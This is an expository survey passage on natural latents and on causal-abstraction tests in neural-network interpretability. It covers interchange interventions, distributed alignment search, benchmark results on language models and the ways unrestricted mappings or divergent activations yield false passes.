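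The same work partly answers the question of which things to group together. A customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender knows which other drinks count. Suppose drinks of the same kind share a natural latent and drinks of different kinds share no information. Then there is only one way to sort the drinks into kinds, because any two that share information must be of the same kind. The customer and the bartender can each find this sorting without many labelled examples. But this assumes that both already divide the world into individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell admit is a drastic simplification.

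The second workaround is to keep the probabilities but look for latents that stay natural when the mixture changes. For the channel, one such latent is "the message if the output matches the input, and otherwise blank". Someone who has seen only the input or only the output can work out this latent except for whether the message got through, which is at most one bit of uncertainty. The mediation error is negligible, so the latent is natural to within about one bit out of a million, however likely the channel is to work. Alice and Bob also agree exactly on what each value of this latent implies about the two strings, and disagree only about which value to expect.

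Wentworth and Lorell proved a general result of this kind for a mixture of several distributions and a fixed rule that assigns a latent to the observables. If the latent is natural over the mixture with error ε, and small changes in the mixture's weights don't change the error, then the error under a component with weight α is at most ε/α. For a component with weight 1/10, the error can grow at most tenfold. For a component with weight 2⁻⁵⁰, an error of a billionth of a bit could become a million bits, as happens to Alice's original latent if the channel is broken.

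The motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. A commenter explained that if a latent stays natural in any mixture of red cars and red apples, it cannot depend on whether the objects are cars or apples, which leaves redness.

Finding a robust latent takes some ingenuity, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests an automatic method called resampling. For each observable, the agent draws a new value from its probability distribution for that observable given the others, and these new values make up the latent. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ in content by about a million bits, but their inferences about the strings from a given latent value differ by only about 100 bits on average. A July 2024 addition proves a bound for the general case, but the bound grows with the number of observables, and the post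 calls it mediocre.

None of these latents restores the original guarantee. Bob can still use a constant, which mediates almost perfectly under his own probabilities, and Alice cannot recover the message from it. She would have to assume that Bob keeps track of the possibility that the channel works. A commenter suggested that realistic agents keep a separate latent for each rival hypothesis. That is plausible for hypotheses with a reasonable chance of being true, but much less so for one with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

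### Latents that the observables do not determine

Even when Alice and Bob agree perfectly, the guarantee covers only latents that each observable nearly determines. Stochastic natural latents only have to meet the weaker condition that neither observable adds information about the latent once the other is known.

This weaker condition isn't enough for translation. Suppose Alice's latent in the toy gas is hot-or-cold together with the result of a private coin flip. Given this latent, the two chunks are independent, and someone who has seen one chunk learns nothing more about the latent from the other. Alice's latent is therefore an exact stochastic natural latent. But Bob's model has no information about the coin flip, so his latent leaves one bit of uncertainty about Alice's.

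*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* describes an older version of the central theorem for stochastic latents and a newer one for deterministic latents. Wentworth and Lorell had known all along that deterministic latents gave a cleaner theory, but they used stochastic ones at first because they worried that the stricter condition would exclude too many real cases.

They conjectured that, as in the exact case, every stochastic natural latent has a deterministic counterpart, which meets the stricter condition with errors only a modest multiple of the original's. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and four months later they announced a proof of their own.

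The proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* began by resampling the latent from one observable. In the bathroom example, this means looking at the mirror, forgetting the actual temperature and drawing a new one from those that fit the mirror's state. The new temperature depends on the goose pimples only through the mirror, so one redundancy condition now holds exactly. Wentworth and Lorell then adjusted the latent until none of its errors could be reduced without increasing another. Finally, they merged any values that led to the same predictions, which left a deterministic latent.

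The claim that resampling does little damage to the other redundancy condition came from an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, and is false. Harwood and Gillen describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) how they set out to improve the proof's bound and found the flaw after about 20 hours of work. With Lorell's help, they then built examples in which resampling multiplies the error by arbitrarily large factors.

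The problem seems to come from how KL divergence weights outcomes. The original latent's errors are averages over combinations of observables and latent values, weighted by each combination's probability under that latent. Resampling can make a rare combination common, and a small average error does little to limit the error on rare combinations.

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem still held, because its proof starts from deterministic latents and never uses the conjecture. But without the conjecture, some good stochastic natural latents might have had no deterministic counterpart, and the theorem would not have applied to them.

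Wentworth and Lorell at one point thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory, and they began to ask whether KL divergence was the wrong way to measure error. In October 2025, Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* showed that the failed step works under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and never exceeds one bit. Measured this way, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original errors.

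Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure everywhere. It has an obvious advantage in the channel example, where it puts Alice and Bob nearly the maximum of one bit apart. But KL divergence has a clear meaning as the loss from predicting or compressing data with the wrong probabilities, and a learning system benefits from minimising that loss. Many of Wentworth and Lorell's proofs also rely on KL divergences adding up across independent variables.

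Harwood and Gillen doubted a new measure was necessary. They searched numerically for a distribution whose best deterministic latent was much worse than its best stochastic one. The largest ratio of total errors they found was about 1.82, for observables with two values each. A longer search over observables with three values gave ratios of about 1.79. They came close to a proof for two fair coin flips with any degree of correlation, but had no promising method for the general case.

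One of their ideas used only three simple latents: a constant, a copy of the first observable and a copy of the second. The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent's error were at least some fixed fraction of the smallest error among these three. A commenter showed that this cannot work in general. The toy gas is a counterexample, because hot-or-cold has no error while each of the three simple latents has an error of one bit.

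Lorell's computer-checked proof, announced on 11 August 2026, settled the conjecture for two observables using the original KL-based errors. Commenters reduced the constant C, which limits the ratio of the two total errors, to 96, and a later proof checked in Lean brings it below 7. A computer-assisted calculation outside Lean found a distribution for which C must be greater than 2. Another commenter posted a Lean proof for more than two observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

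The bound combines with the translation theorem. If Alice finds a stochastic natural latent whose errors total 0.01 bits, there is a deterministic latent whose errors total less than 0.07 bits. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, knowing it leaves less than 0.07 bits of uncertainty about that deterministic latent.

The result concerns the sum of the errors, and a version that bounded each error separately would be false. In the earlier example, X1 is a coin flip and X2 is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. A latent that reveals X1 one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank has a mediation error 1% lower than a constant's, and its redundancy errors add up to only about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent with a mediation error that low has at least 0.47 bits of redundancy error, 100 times as much. Making the latent blank more often increases this ratio without limit. The sum avoids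 this problem because a constant is deterministic and has nearly the same total error as the mostly blank latent.

Even with C below 7, the guarantee is too weak for the standard example of an unknown coin. With two batches of 1,000 flips, the coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, but each batch adds about half a bit of information about the bias to what the other provides. The stochastic errors add up to about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of just under 7 bits. A latent that always takes the same value has a smaller error, about 3.9 bits, which is all the information the two batches share.

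## Testing whether a simple causal model describes a given network

Testing for causal abstraction, unlike testing for a natural latent, involves changing the activations inside a particular network. Activations are the numbers that the network's neurons compute on a given input.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and the correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. Two pentagons followed by two triangles should give True, while two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square should give False. The obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the results. To find out whether a network that solves the task works this way, a researcher goes through five steps:

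1. Write the high-level model. Here it has a variable for each of the four shapes, a variable Y1 for whether the first pair matches, a variable Y2 for whether the second pair matches, and an output that is True if Y1 and Y2 are equal.
2. Choose which internal parts of the network stand for each variable, such as one group of neurons for Y1 and another for Y2.
3. Choose the interventions: which variables to change, and which inputs to take their new values from.
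4. Run interchange interventions. The network processes a "base" input, but the researcher sets the chosen part to the value it takes on a different "source" input. The researcher then does the same to the matching variable in the high-level model.
5. Report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of these interventions for which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

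*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of finding structure inside language models, includes an example that shows why the fourth step is informative. The hypothesis is that a network adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one from the units column. During this addition, the researcher sets the part that supposedly stores the carry to the value it has when the network adds 30 and 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 32, which is the wrong answer to both sums.

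Taking the new value from a real input also ensures that the chosen part only receives values it could have in normal use. If the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and IIA is how often the network and the high-level model give the same answer.

### The commuting condition

Let L be the low-level model, H the high-level model and i an intervention on L. L_i is L with that intervention in force, and Solve(L_i) is the list of values that all its variables then take. The alignment map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a second map, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The commuting condition is that, for every intervention i in the chosen set,

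τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

The left side is the result of intervening and then translating, and the right side is the result of translating and then intervening.

Beckers and Halpern found it too permissive to let τ and ω be chosen separately, and constructive abstraction prevents this. It gives each high-level variable X its own cluster of low-level variables. Clusters cannot overlap, and the test ignores any low-level variables left over. A function π_X translates the cluster's values into values of X, and these functions together make up τ. They also determine ω, because setting a whole cluster to z corresponds to setting X to π_X(z). An intervention on only part of a cluster has no translation, so the test does not cover it.

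Nobody knows in advance what a given pattern of activations means, so Geiger and colleagues stipulate the translation π_X. If a cluster takes the value z on some input, π_X maps z to the value X has when the high-level model runs on that input. But if the cluster takes the same value on two inputs for which X differs, no consistent translation exists, and the high-level model is not an abstraction of the network under that choice of clusters.

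The commuting condition either holds or fails, whereas IIA is a matter of degree. It is the average rate at which the network's output matches the high-level model's, over interventions drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses, and it compares only outputs. Others have proposed using the largest error over all interventions instead. An average is easier to estimate from a sample, but it can stay high when the high-level model fails badly in rare cases.

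### A network built by hand

Geiger and colleagues built a small network whose weights make it follow the two-step method for hierarchical equality. The network receives each shape as a pair of numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle.

The first hidden layer has eight neurons. The first four contain the positive and negative parts of the differences between the first two shapes, so their sum is the distance D1 between those shapes. If the shapes match, all four neurons are zero. The last four neurons do the same for the second pair, and their sum is D2. The rest of the network combines the two distances into a score:

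score = |D1 − D2| − (1 − ε)(D1 + D2)

Here ε is a small positive number, say 0.1. If both pairs match, the score is zero. If only one pair matches, the score is ε times the other pair's distance, which is positive. If neither matches, the score is negative, because the distances between different shapes (1.30, 1.58 and 1.62) are too similar for |D1 − D2| to be large. So a positive score means False and any other score means True. (The published description labels the outputs the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

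In the correct mapping, the first four neurons stand for Y1 and the last four for Y2. Four zeros translate into True, and any other pattern that occurs translates into False. The second hidden layer belongs to no cluster.

Suppose the base input is two pentagons, a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. The source input is a square, a pentagon and two triangles. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again False. If the researcher sets Y2 in the high-level model to its value on the source, both pairs count as matching and the output becomes True. The corresponding intervention in the network sets the last four neurons to zero. D1 and D2 are then both zero, so the score is zero and the network outputs True, as predicted.

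Now suppose the researcher gets the mapping backwards, with the last four neurons standing for Y1 and the first four for Y2. The table shows what happens when the researcher sets Y2 from each of two sources, with the same base as before:

| Source | Mapping | D1 | D2 | Score | Network | High-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | True | True |
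| Square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | Backwards | 1.58 | 1.62 | −2.84 | True | True |
| Pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | True | True |
| Pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle | Backwards | 0 | 1.62 | 0.16 | False | True |

With the original source, the backwards mapping passes by luck. The intervention makes both pairs count as different, although both match in the high-level model. The answer is True in either case. With the second source, the mapping fails. The intervention replaces four zeros with four zeros, so the network still outputs False, while the high-level model predicts True.

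The two sources also show that the backwards mapping has no consistent translation. The last four neurons are all zero on both, but Y1, which they supposedly represent, is False on one and True on the other.

The backwards mapping has an IIA of 41/81, or about 51%, over all combinations of base and source. This is close to chance because the high-level model's prediction and the network's output are independent. The prediction depends on the first pair of the base and the second pair of the source, while the output depends on the other two pairs.

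The correct mapping scores 100%. Each of the four positions can hold any of three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs. There are therefore 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources, one for each intermediate variable. The network is small enough for Geiger and colleagues to check the commuting condition on every combination by computer.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

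Training doesn't usually give each concept its own neurons. The problem already appears in a tiny network described by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Its inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and it should output True only if both are 1. The high-level model copies the first input to V1 and the second to V2, then checks whether both are true. The network has two hidden neurons, which contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

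H1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

H2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

It outputs True if H1 + H2 is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs.

Suppose the researcher maps V1 to H1 and V2 to H2. The base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the intervention is on V1. The high-level model now has both variables true, so it predicts True. In the network, H1 changes to 0.60 and H2 stays at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs False. This is the only failure among the 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA for V1 is 94%. However, a single failure breaks the commuting condition.

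The high-level model is fine, but the mapping is wrong. If the two activations are treated as the coordinates of a point in a plane, rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives new coordinates equal to x1 and x2. The researcher can replace the first new coordinate with its value from the source input, convert back to the original axes and run the rest of the network. The activations then add up to 1.88 and the network outputs True. All 16 pairs now pass. The new axes are legitimate because a rotation is reversible, so it loses no information about the activations.

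Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a suitable rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions, k, to assign to each high-level variable. The search starts from a random rotation, R, and repeats the following steps over many pairs of base and source:

1. Rotate the layer's activations on the base and on the source.
2. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
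3. Rotate back and let the network compute its output.
4. Compare this output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error.

The search keeps the network's weights and the high-level model fixed and changes only the mapping. It adjusts R by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. Before DAS, researchers had to test groups of neurons one by one.

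In 2023, Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to solve hierarchical equality perfectly and looked for Y1 and Y2 inside them. In the first layer of a network 16 neurons wide, DAS found a mapping with an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In later layers DAS never scored above 67%, which suggests the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons.

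They also checked whether the dimensions assigned to Y1 stored whether the two shapes matched, or only the shapes themselves, which later layers could then compare. They ran a second search within those dimensions for the identity of the first shape, and it scored about 50%, which is chance. The network seems to have stored whether the shapes matched separately from what they were.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model from 2018. Geiger and colleagues trained it further to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, for example "car" instead of "taxi". Their high-level model had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contained a negation. DAS again reached 100%. But when they searched within the dimensions for entailment, they could identify the two words with an IIA of up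 to 98%, so the "entailment variable" was apparently a pair of word representations.

Both sets of figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to train the rotation.

### Results on language models

Later methods automate some choices that DAS leaves to the researcher. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over the number of dimensions. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), Boundless DAS learns this number along with the rotation, and HyperDAS uses a second network to choose where to intervene. Researchers still use plain DAS, for example in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which argues that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition.

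The most systematic comparison of methods is the causal-variable track of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Each method has to find given high-level variables inside small open language models. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B, with IIA in per cent, averaged over layers and test sets, and the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole activation vector |
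|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: letter of the answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| City: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Two-digit addition: the carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

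The autoencoder features come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features did no better than neurons here, although many researchers had hoped they would be better units of analysis. DAS did best overall, which is not surprising because it is the only method that uses the high-level model to construct its features. The others use that model only to select from existing features.

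As a check, the last column gives the score when the researcher skips the search and copies every activation in the vector from the source. For the letter of the answer, this score is 100% in the best layer. Once the network has computed the letter, copying every activation copies the letter too, so a perfect score is easy to get for a variable this close to the output.

The position of the answer is a harder test. If the correct choice is second in the base and fourth in the source, replacing the base's position with the source's should make the network output the letter of the fourth choice in the base. That letter may be neither the base's answer nor the source's. The score of 91% in the best layer is fairly strong evidence that Llama computes the answer's position before retrieving its letter.

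The city questions require the intervention to be selective. Replacing Paris's continent with Tokyo's in the network should change the answer to "Which continent is it on?" but not the answer about Paris's language. Half of the test questions are about an attribute that should stay the same, so an intervention that copies everything about Tokyo gets many of them wrong.

The clearest failure in the benchmark is on the carry. Half of the test pairs are random, and about half of those require no change in the answer, so an intervention that did nothing would score roughly 25%. DAS scored 54% on Llama and 31% on Gemma-2, a smaller model from Google. Mueller and colleagues consider Gemma's result no better than chance. They suggest that these models might not have a carry variable, or might encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate. Because of the second possibility, a low score is evidence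 against the high-level model only under the kinds of mapping the researcher tried.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the same benchmark. Only one team entered the causal-variable track. It added non-linear steps to the training of DAS and raised the scores on all three city variables in Llama, for example from 58% to 70% for the country. The one variant it tried on the carry scored 53%, about the same as DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the network.

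A newer attempt to find the carry did no better. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied Boundless DAS to two versions of a language model solving four-digit addition problems, using pairs of problems for which changing the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the output changed to the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. These figures are far lower than the benchmark's, but the test was also stricter, since an intervention with no effect would score zero.

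### What a perfect score certifies

Exhaustive testing showed that the hand-built network outputs what the high-level model predicts on all 81 inputs and after any interchange intervention on the two clusters. Large networks have too many inputs to test them all, so researchers test a sample. If the network's output matches the model's prediction for 1,000 randomly chosen interventions, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the interventions they sampled from would fail. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes only interventions for which the network gets both the base and the source right, so its scores don't help explain the network's mistakes.

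The match between the high-level model and the network is guaranteed only for the inputs tested. Suppose the hand-built network is given a fourth shape, a hexagon, whose two numbers place it only 0.05 from the pentagon. If the input is a pentagon and a hexagon followed by a triangle and a square, neither pair matches, so the answer should be True. But D1 is 0.05 and D2 is 1.62, which gives a score of about 0.07, and the network outputs False. The high-level model, which described the network perfectly for three shapes, is therefore wrong about it once the hexagon is added.

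The set of interventions matters in the same way. Even with the original three shapes, a researcher could set the first four neurons to values that add up to 0.05. No input produces such values, so they translate into neither True nor False, and the perfect score can't be used to predict what the network will do. It also can't be used to predict the effects of interventions on a single neuron in a cluster or on the second hidden layer.

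A perfect score also does not rule out other high-level models. A model that has Y1 but no Y2, and compares the second pair only at the last step, passes every test on the hand-built network too. It is a correct but less detailed description. BERT's perfect score for entailment was likewise compatible with a more detailed description in terms of individual words. So if a model containing a concept passes, the researcher can conclude that the mapped part of the network plays that concept's role in producing the output, but the network may still have finer or additional structure.

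Finally, the result applies only to one set of weights. A second network could solve hierarchical equality by storing all four shapes until the last layer and comparing them there. It would give the same answers as the hand-built network on every input, but no part of it would stand for Y1. To learn whether the second network has the concept, a researcher must find a new mapping and run the interventions again.

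## How the choice of mapping and interventions can produce a false pass

A researcher who is free to choose both the mapping and the interventions can sometimes get a perfect score for a high-level model that has nothing to do with how the network works. Beckers and Halpern described an early form of this problem in 2018. They built three counterexamples to weaker definitions of abstraction and made the definition stricter after each one.

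### Three early counterexamples

Rubenstein and colleagues define an exact transformation by comparing the probabilities of outcomes in two models. Two unrelated models, say of a gas heater and an election, can meet this definition if each has a single starting condition with probability 1 and neither allows interventions. Mapping every state of the heater to the election's one possible result makes the election model an exact transformation of the heater model, and a similar mapping works in the other direction. Beckers and Halpern ruled this out by requiring the match to hold for every probability distribution over the low-level model's starting conditions.

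That still allows a false pass between two models with two variables each. In the first model, a lamp follows its switch, and in the second, the lamp and switch are independent. Suppose the only interventions allowed are setting the switch in the first model, and setting the switch and lamp to the same position in the second. In both models, the switch and lamp then end up both on or both off, so each model counts as an abstraction of the other, although the switch controls the lamp only in the first. This false pass depends on pairing "set the switch" with "set the switch and the lamp". To prevent such pairings, Beckers and Halpern let the mapping between states determine which interventions correspond. Here that mapping leaves every state unchanged, so setting the switch alone must have the same effect in both models. It affects the lamp only in the first, so the pair fails.

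The last counterexample adds a master switch to the high-level model. The switch is always on, but if it were off, the other variables could behave in any way. No low-level state corresponds to "off", yet the high-level model passes because the switch is never off. Requiring every high-level state to correspond to at least one low-level state prevents this.

A strict definition can also reject a sensible description. Suppose the low-level model gives an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model gives its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of the two energies possible, so the definition pairs this intervention with doing nothing to the high-level model. But if the velocity and height stay the same, changing the mass changes both energies, so the high-level model fails the test. It passes if the researcher allows only interventions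 that set all three low-level variables together. Beckers and Halpern consider the resulting abstraction sensible and useful, so they let the researcher choose which interventions to allow.

Constructive abstraction, their strictest definition, excludes all three counterexamples. But the researcher still chooses which low-level variables to group together and, in DAS, which rotation to use. A rotation is only one kind of reversible function, and the definition of causal abstraction gives no reason to use only rotations.

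### How a mapping can do the computation itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the researcher may apply any reversible function to each layer's activations. They proved that any high-level model that solves a task then passes every possible interchange intervention on any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
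2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer, without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each high-level variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfies the second if it has random weights and computes with unlimited precision.

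The proof builds a mapping that contains the answers. A small example uses hierarchical equality, the task of saying whether two pairs of shapes both match or both differ. Suppose a network copies the four shapes into its first hidden layer as eight numbers, and its later layers compare them using the same score as the hand-built network. Suppose also that a high-level model of this network has only one intermediate variable, V, which is the correct answer, flipped if the first shape is a square. The model's last step looks at the first shape again and undoes the flip. This model gets every input right, but it is a deliberately implausible account of how the network works.

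The researcher can still make it pass:

1. Number the 81 possible inputs. When the activations come from input *n*, the mapping sets all eight new coordinates to *n*.
2. Assign the first coordinate to V. To translate it, look up the input with that number and calculate V.
3. Run an interchange intervention. The first coordinate becomes the source's number, *m*, while the other seven keep the base's number, *n*.
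4. Convert the coordinates back into activations. No input produces unequal coordinates, so the researcher can decide what they turn into. For each of the 6,480 unequal pairs of *m* and *n*, calculate the high-level model's prediction and choose activations that make the network give that answer.
5. Let the later layers run. They output the prediction.

Suppose the base is two pentagons, a triangle and a square, and the source is a square, a pentagon and two triangles. The correct answer is False for both. The source begins with a square, so its V is True. The base doesn't begin with a square, so inserting this V makes the high-level model output True. The mapping therefore converts the mixed coordinates into activations extremely close to those for a square, a pentagon, a triangle and a square. Neither pair matches, so the network outputs True, as the high-level model does.

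The mapping stays reversible because each unequal pair gets its own slightly different activations, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Only the fourth step is specific to V, and it happens outside the network. The same method would let a high-level model containing the made-up "ana" property describe a network that classifies DNA. A pass under an unrestricted mapping is therefore no evidence that a network has a concept.

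Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in "triviality arguments" that almost any physical system implements almost any computation under some mapping. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which concerns what it means to explain a system as a computer, cites both work on these arguments and the result by Sutter and colleagues.

### Near-perfect scores on untrained networks

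The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments on hierarchical equality with networks 16 neurons wide. They compared three kinds of mapping: selected neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can also bend and stretch the space of activations.

With rotations, the scores for the two equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiments, but with reversible networks they were nearly perfect in every layer. So unless the network encodes the comparisons linearly, the low scores that Geiger and colleagues found in later layers are not evidence that it had combined them.

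The reversible networks also reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. With another high-level model, whose only variable was a copy of the first shape, the score stayed near 50% even on trained networks. In a follow-up experiment, the mapping scored over 99% on its own training data with 1,000 examples but no more than 55% with 1.28 million, which suggests that it was too small for the task.

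Sutter and colleagues found more extreme results in language models. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with versions saved at many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The high-level model had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the two larger Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, ever learned the task. Yet reversible networks reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size.

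These untrained models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, and the high-level model is not an abstraction of them even by the formal definition. With no intervention, they often give the wrong answer while the high-level model gives the right one. The average can miss this failure because the average is taken over runs with an intervention. In the hierarchical equality experiments, for example, every test changed at least one variable, so the mapping could correct the network's answer in each one.

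The 410-million-parameter model started to get the task right at around training step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before training. Rotations came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy, which is consistent with rotations mostly finding structure created by training.

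### Interventions that create unnatural activations

The intervention can also cause a false pass. An interchange intervention inserts a value that is realistic by itself, but combining it with the rest of the layer may create an activation that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such activations divergent.

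Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough such swaps will produce a point outside any region that isn't a box with sides parallel to the axes.

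They also measured divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one distribution must move to turn it into another. With all three methods, the distance between natural and altered activations was greater than that between two samples of natural activations.

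Some divergence is harmless, so this doesn't make the methods invalid. The altered part of the activations may have no effect on later layers, or those layers may depend only on which side of a boundary a value falls. Suppose they use only the sign of coordinate A, which is usually large and positive when coordinate B is large. A swap could combine a large B with a small positive A. That combination might never occur naturally, but A is still positive, so the output is the same.

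In harmful cases, the altered activations switch on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose hidden units output zero unless their total input is positive. The network chooses class A if the sum of its three hidden units is greater than zero. Each class has two natural activation patterns. The researcher tries to change B into A by adding the average difference between the two classes:

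| Activations entering the hidden layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pattern 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, pattern 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, pattern 1, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, pattern 2, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A patterns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both interventions change the answer to A, so a test based only on outputs would count both as successes. But in the first case the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates, so the result is no evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

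Such an intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a signal from elsewhere in the network that favours C. After the intervention on B's first pattern, the network outputs A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. With natural activations, it would not output C until the signal exceeded 1.25. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would conclude that the intervention just changes the output from B to A. Checking every context is impossible in a large network, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting any divergence that could affect later layers.

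They also tried to reduce divergence during the search for a mapping. For each intervention, they averaged natural activations for which the high-level variables had the values the intervention should produce. A training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, then pushed the altered activations towards this average. Adding a small amount of this penalty to Boundless DAS on a Llama-based language model reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the IIA.

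In a second experiment, they applied the penalty only to the dimensions that the mapping assigned to high-level variables. They used simulated activations with ten classes and trained one mapping with the usual DAS objective and another with the penalty alone. The DAS mapping had an earth mover's distance of 0.032 and an IIA of 99.7%, compared with 0.007 and 99.9% for the penalty mapping. The penalty also did better when they trained the mapping on one group of classes and tested it on another.

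Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and that they can't reliably tell the two apart. The average is also an imperfect target. In their tiny network, the average of the two A patterns gives a sum of zero, so an intervention that matched it exactly would fail to produce A. The high-level model also determines which activations are averaged, so the penalty is not an independent test of that model.

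A mapping can contain the answers even when it uses activations close to natural ones. In the example with V, the fourth step chose activations extremely close to those of a real input. We can tell that the mapping contains the answers because it assigns these activations by lookup, with no regular pattern that would extend to new inputs.

### What each restriction on the mapping assumes

The most common safeguard is to allow only linear mappings such as rotations. This assumes that the network encodes each concept in its own set of directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false for some concept, the test can miss that concept. For example, a network might store two concepts in a plane, one as the distance from the centre and the other as the angle. No rotation separates distance from angle, and swapping the whole plane would change both concepts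 at once. Real networks may use similar encodings. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix.

Rotations can also perform part of the computation being tested for. The network that copies all four shapes into its first hidden layer has no neurons there for Y1, the variable for whether the first pair matches, but a rotation can produce new coordinates proportional to the difference between the first two shapes. Swapping these coordinates makes the later layers compute the distance for the source's first pair, so Y1 passes with an IIA of 100% at a layer where the network has not yet compared any shapes. Whether this is a false pass depends on whether a quantity the network has not yet calculated can count as one of its variables. In the Pythia experiments, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy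 on the task, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even a linear mapping may learn part of the task.

They suggest using linear mappings when there is reason to think the concept is encoded linearly. For Pythia, they lean towards the linear hypothesis because the results with rotations match the model's accuracy during training more closely, but they admit that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. It is also somewhat circular to use a method that assumes linear encoding to find out how a network encodes a concept.

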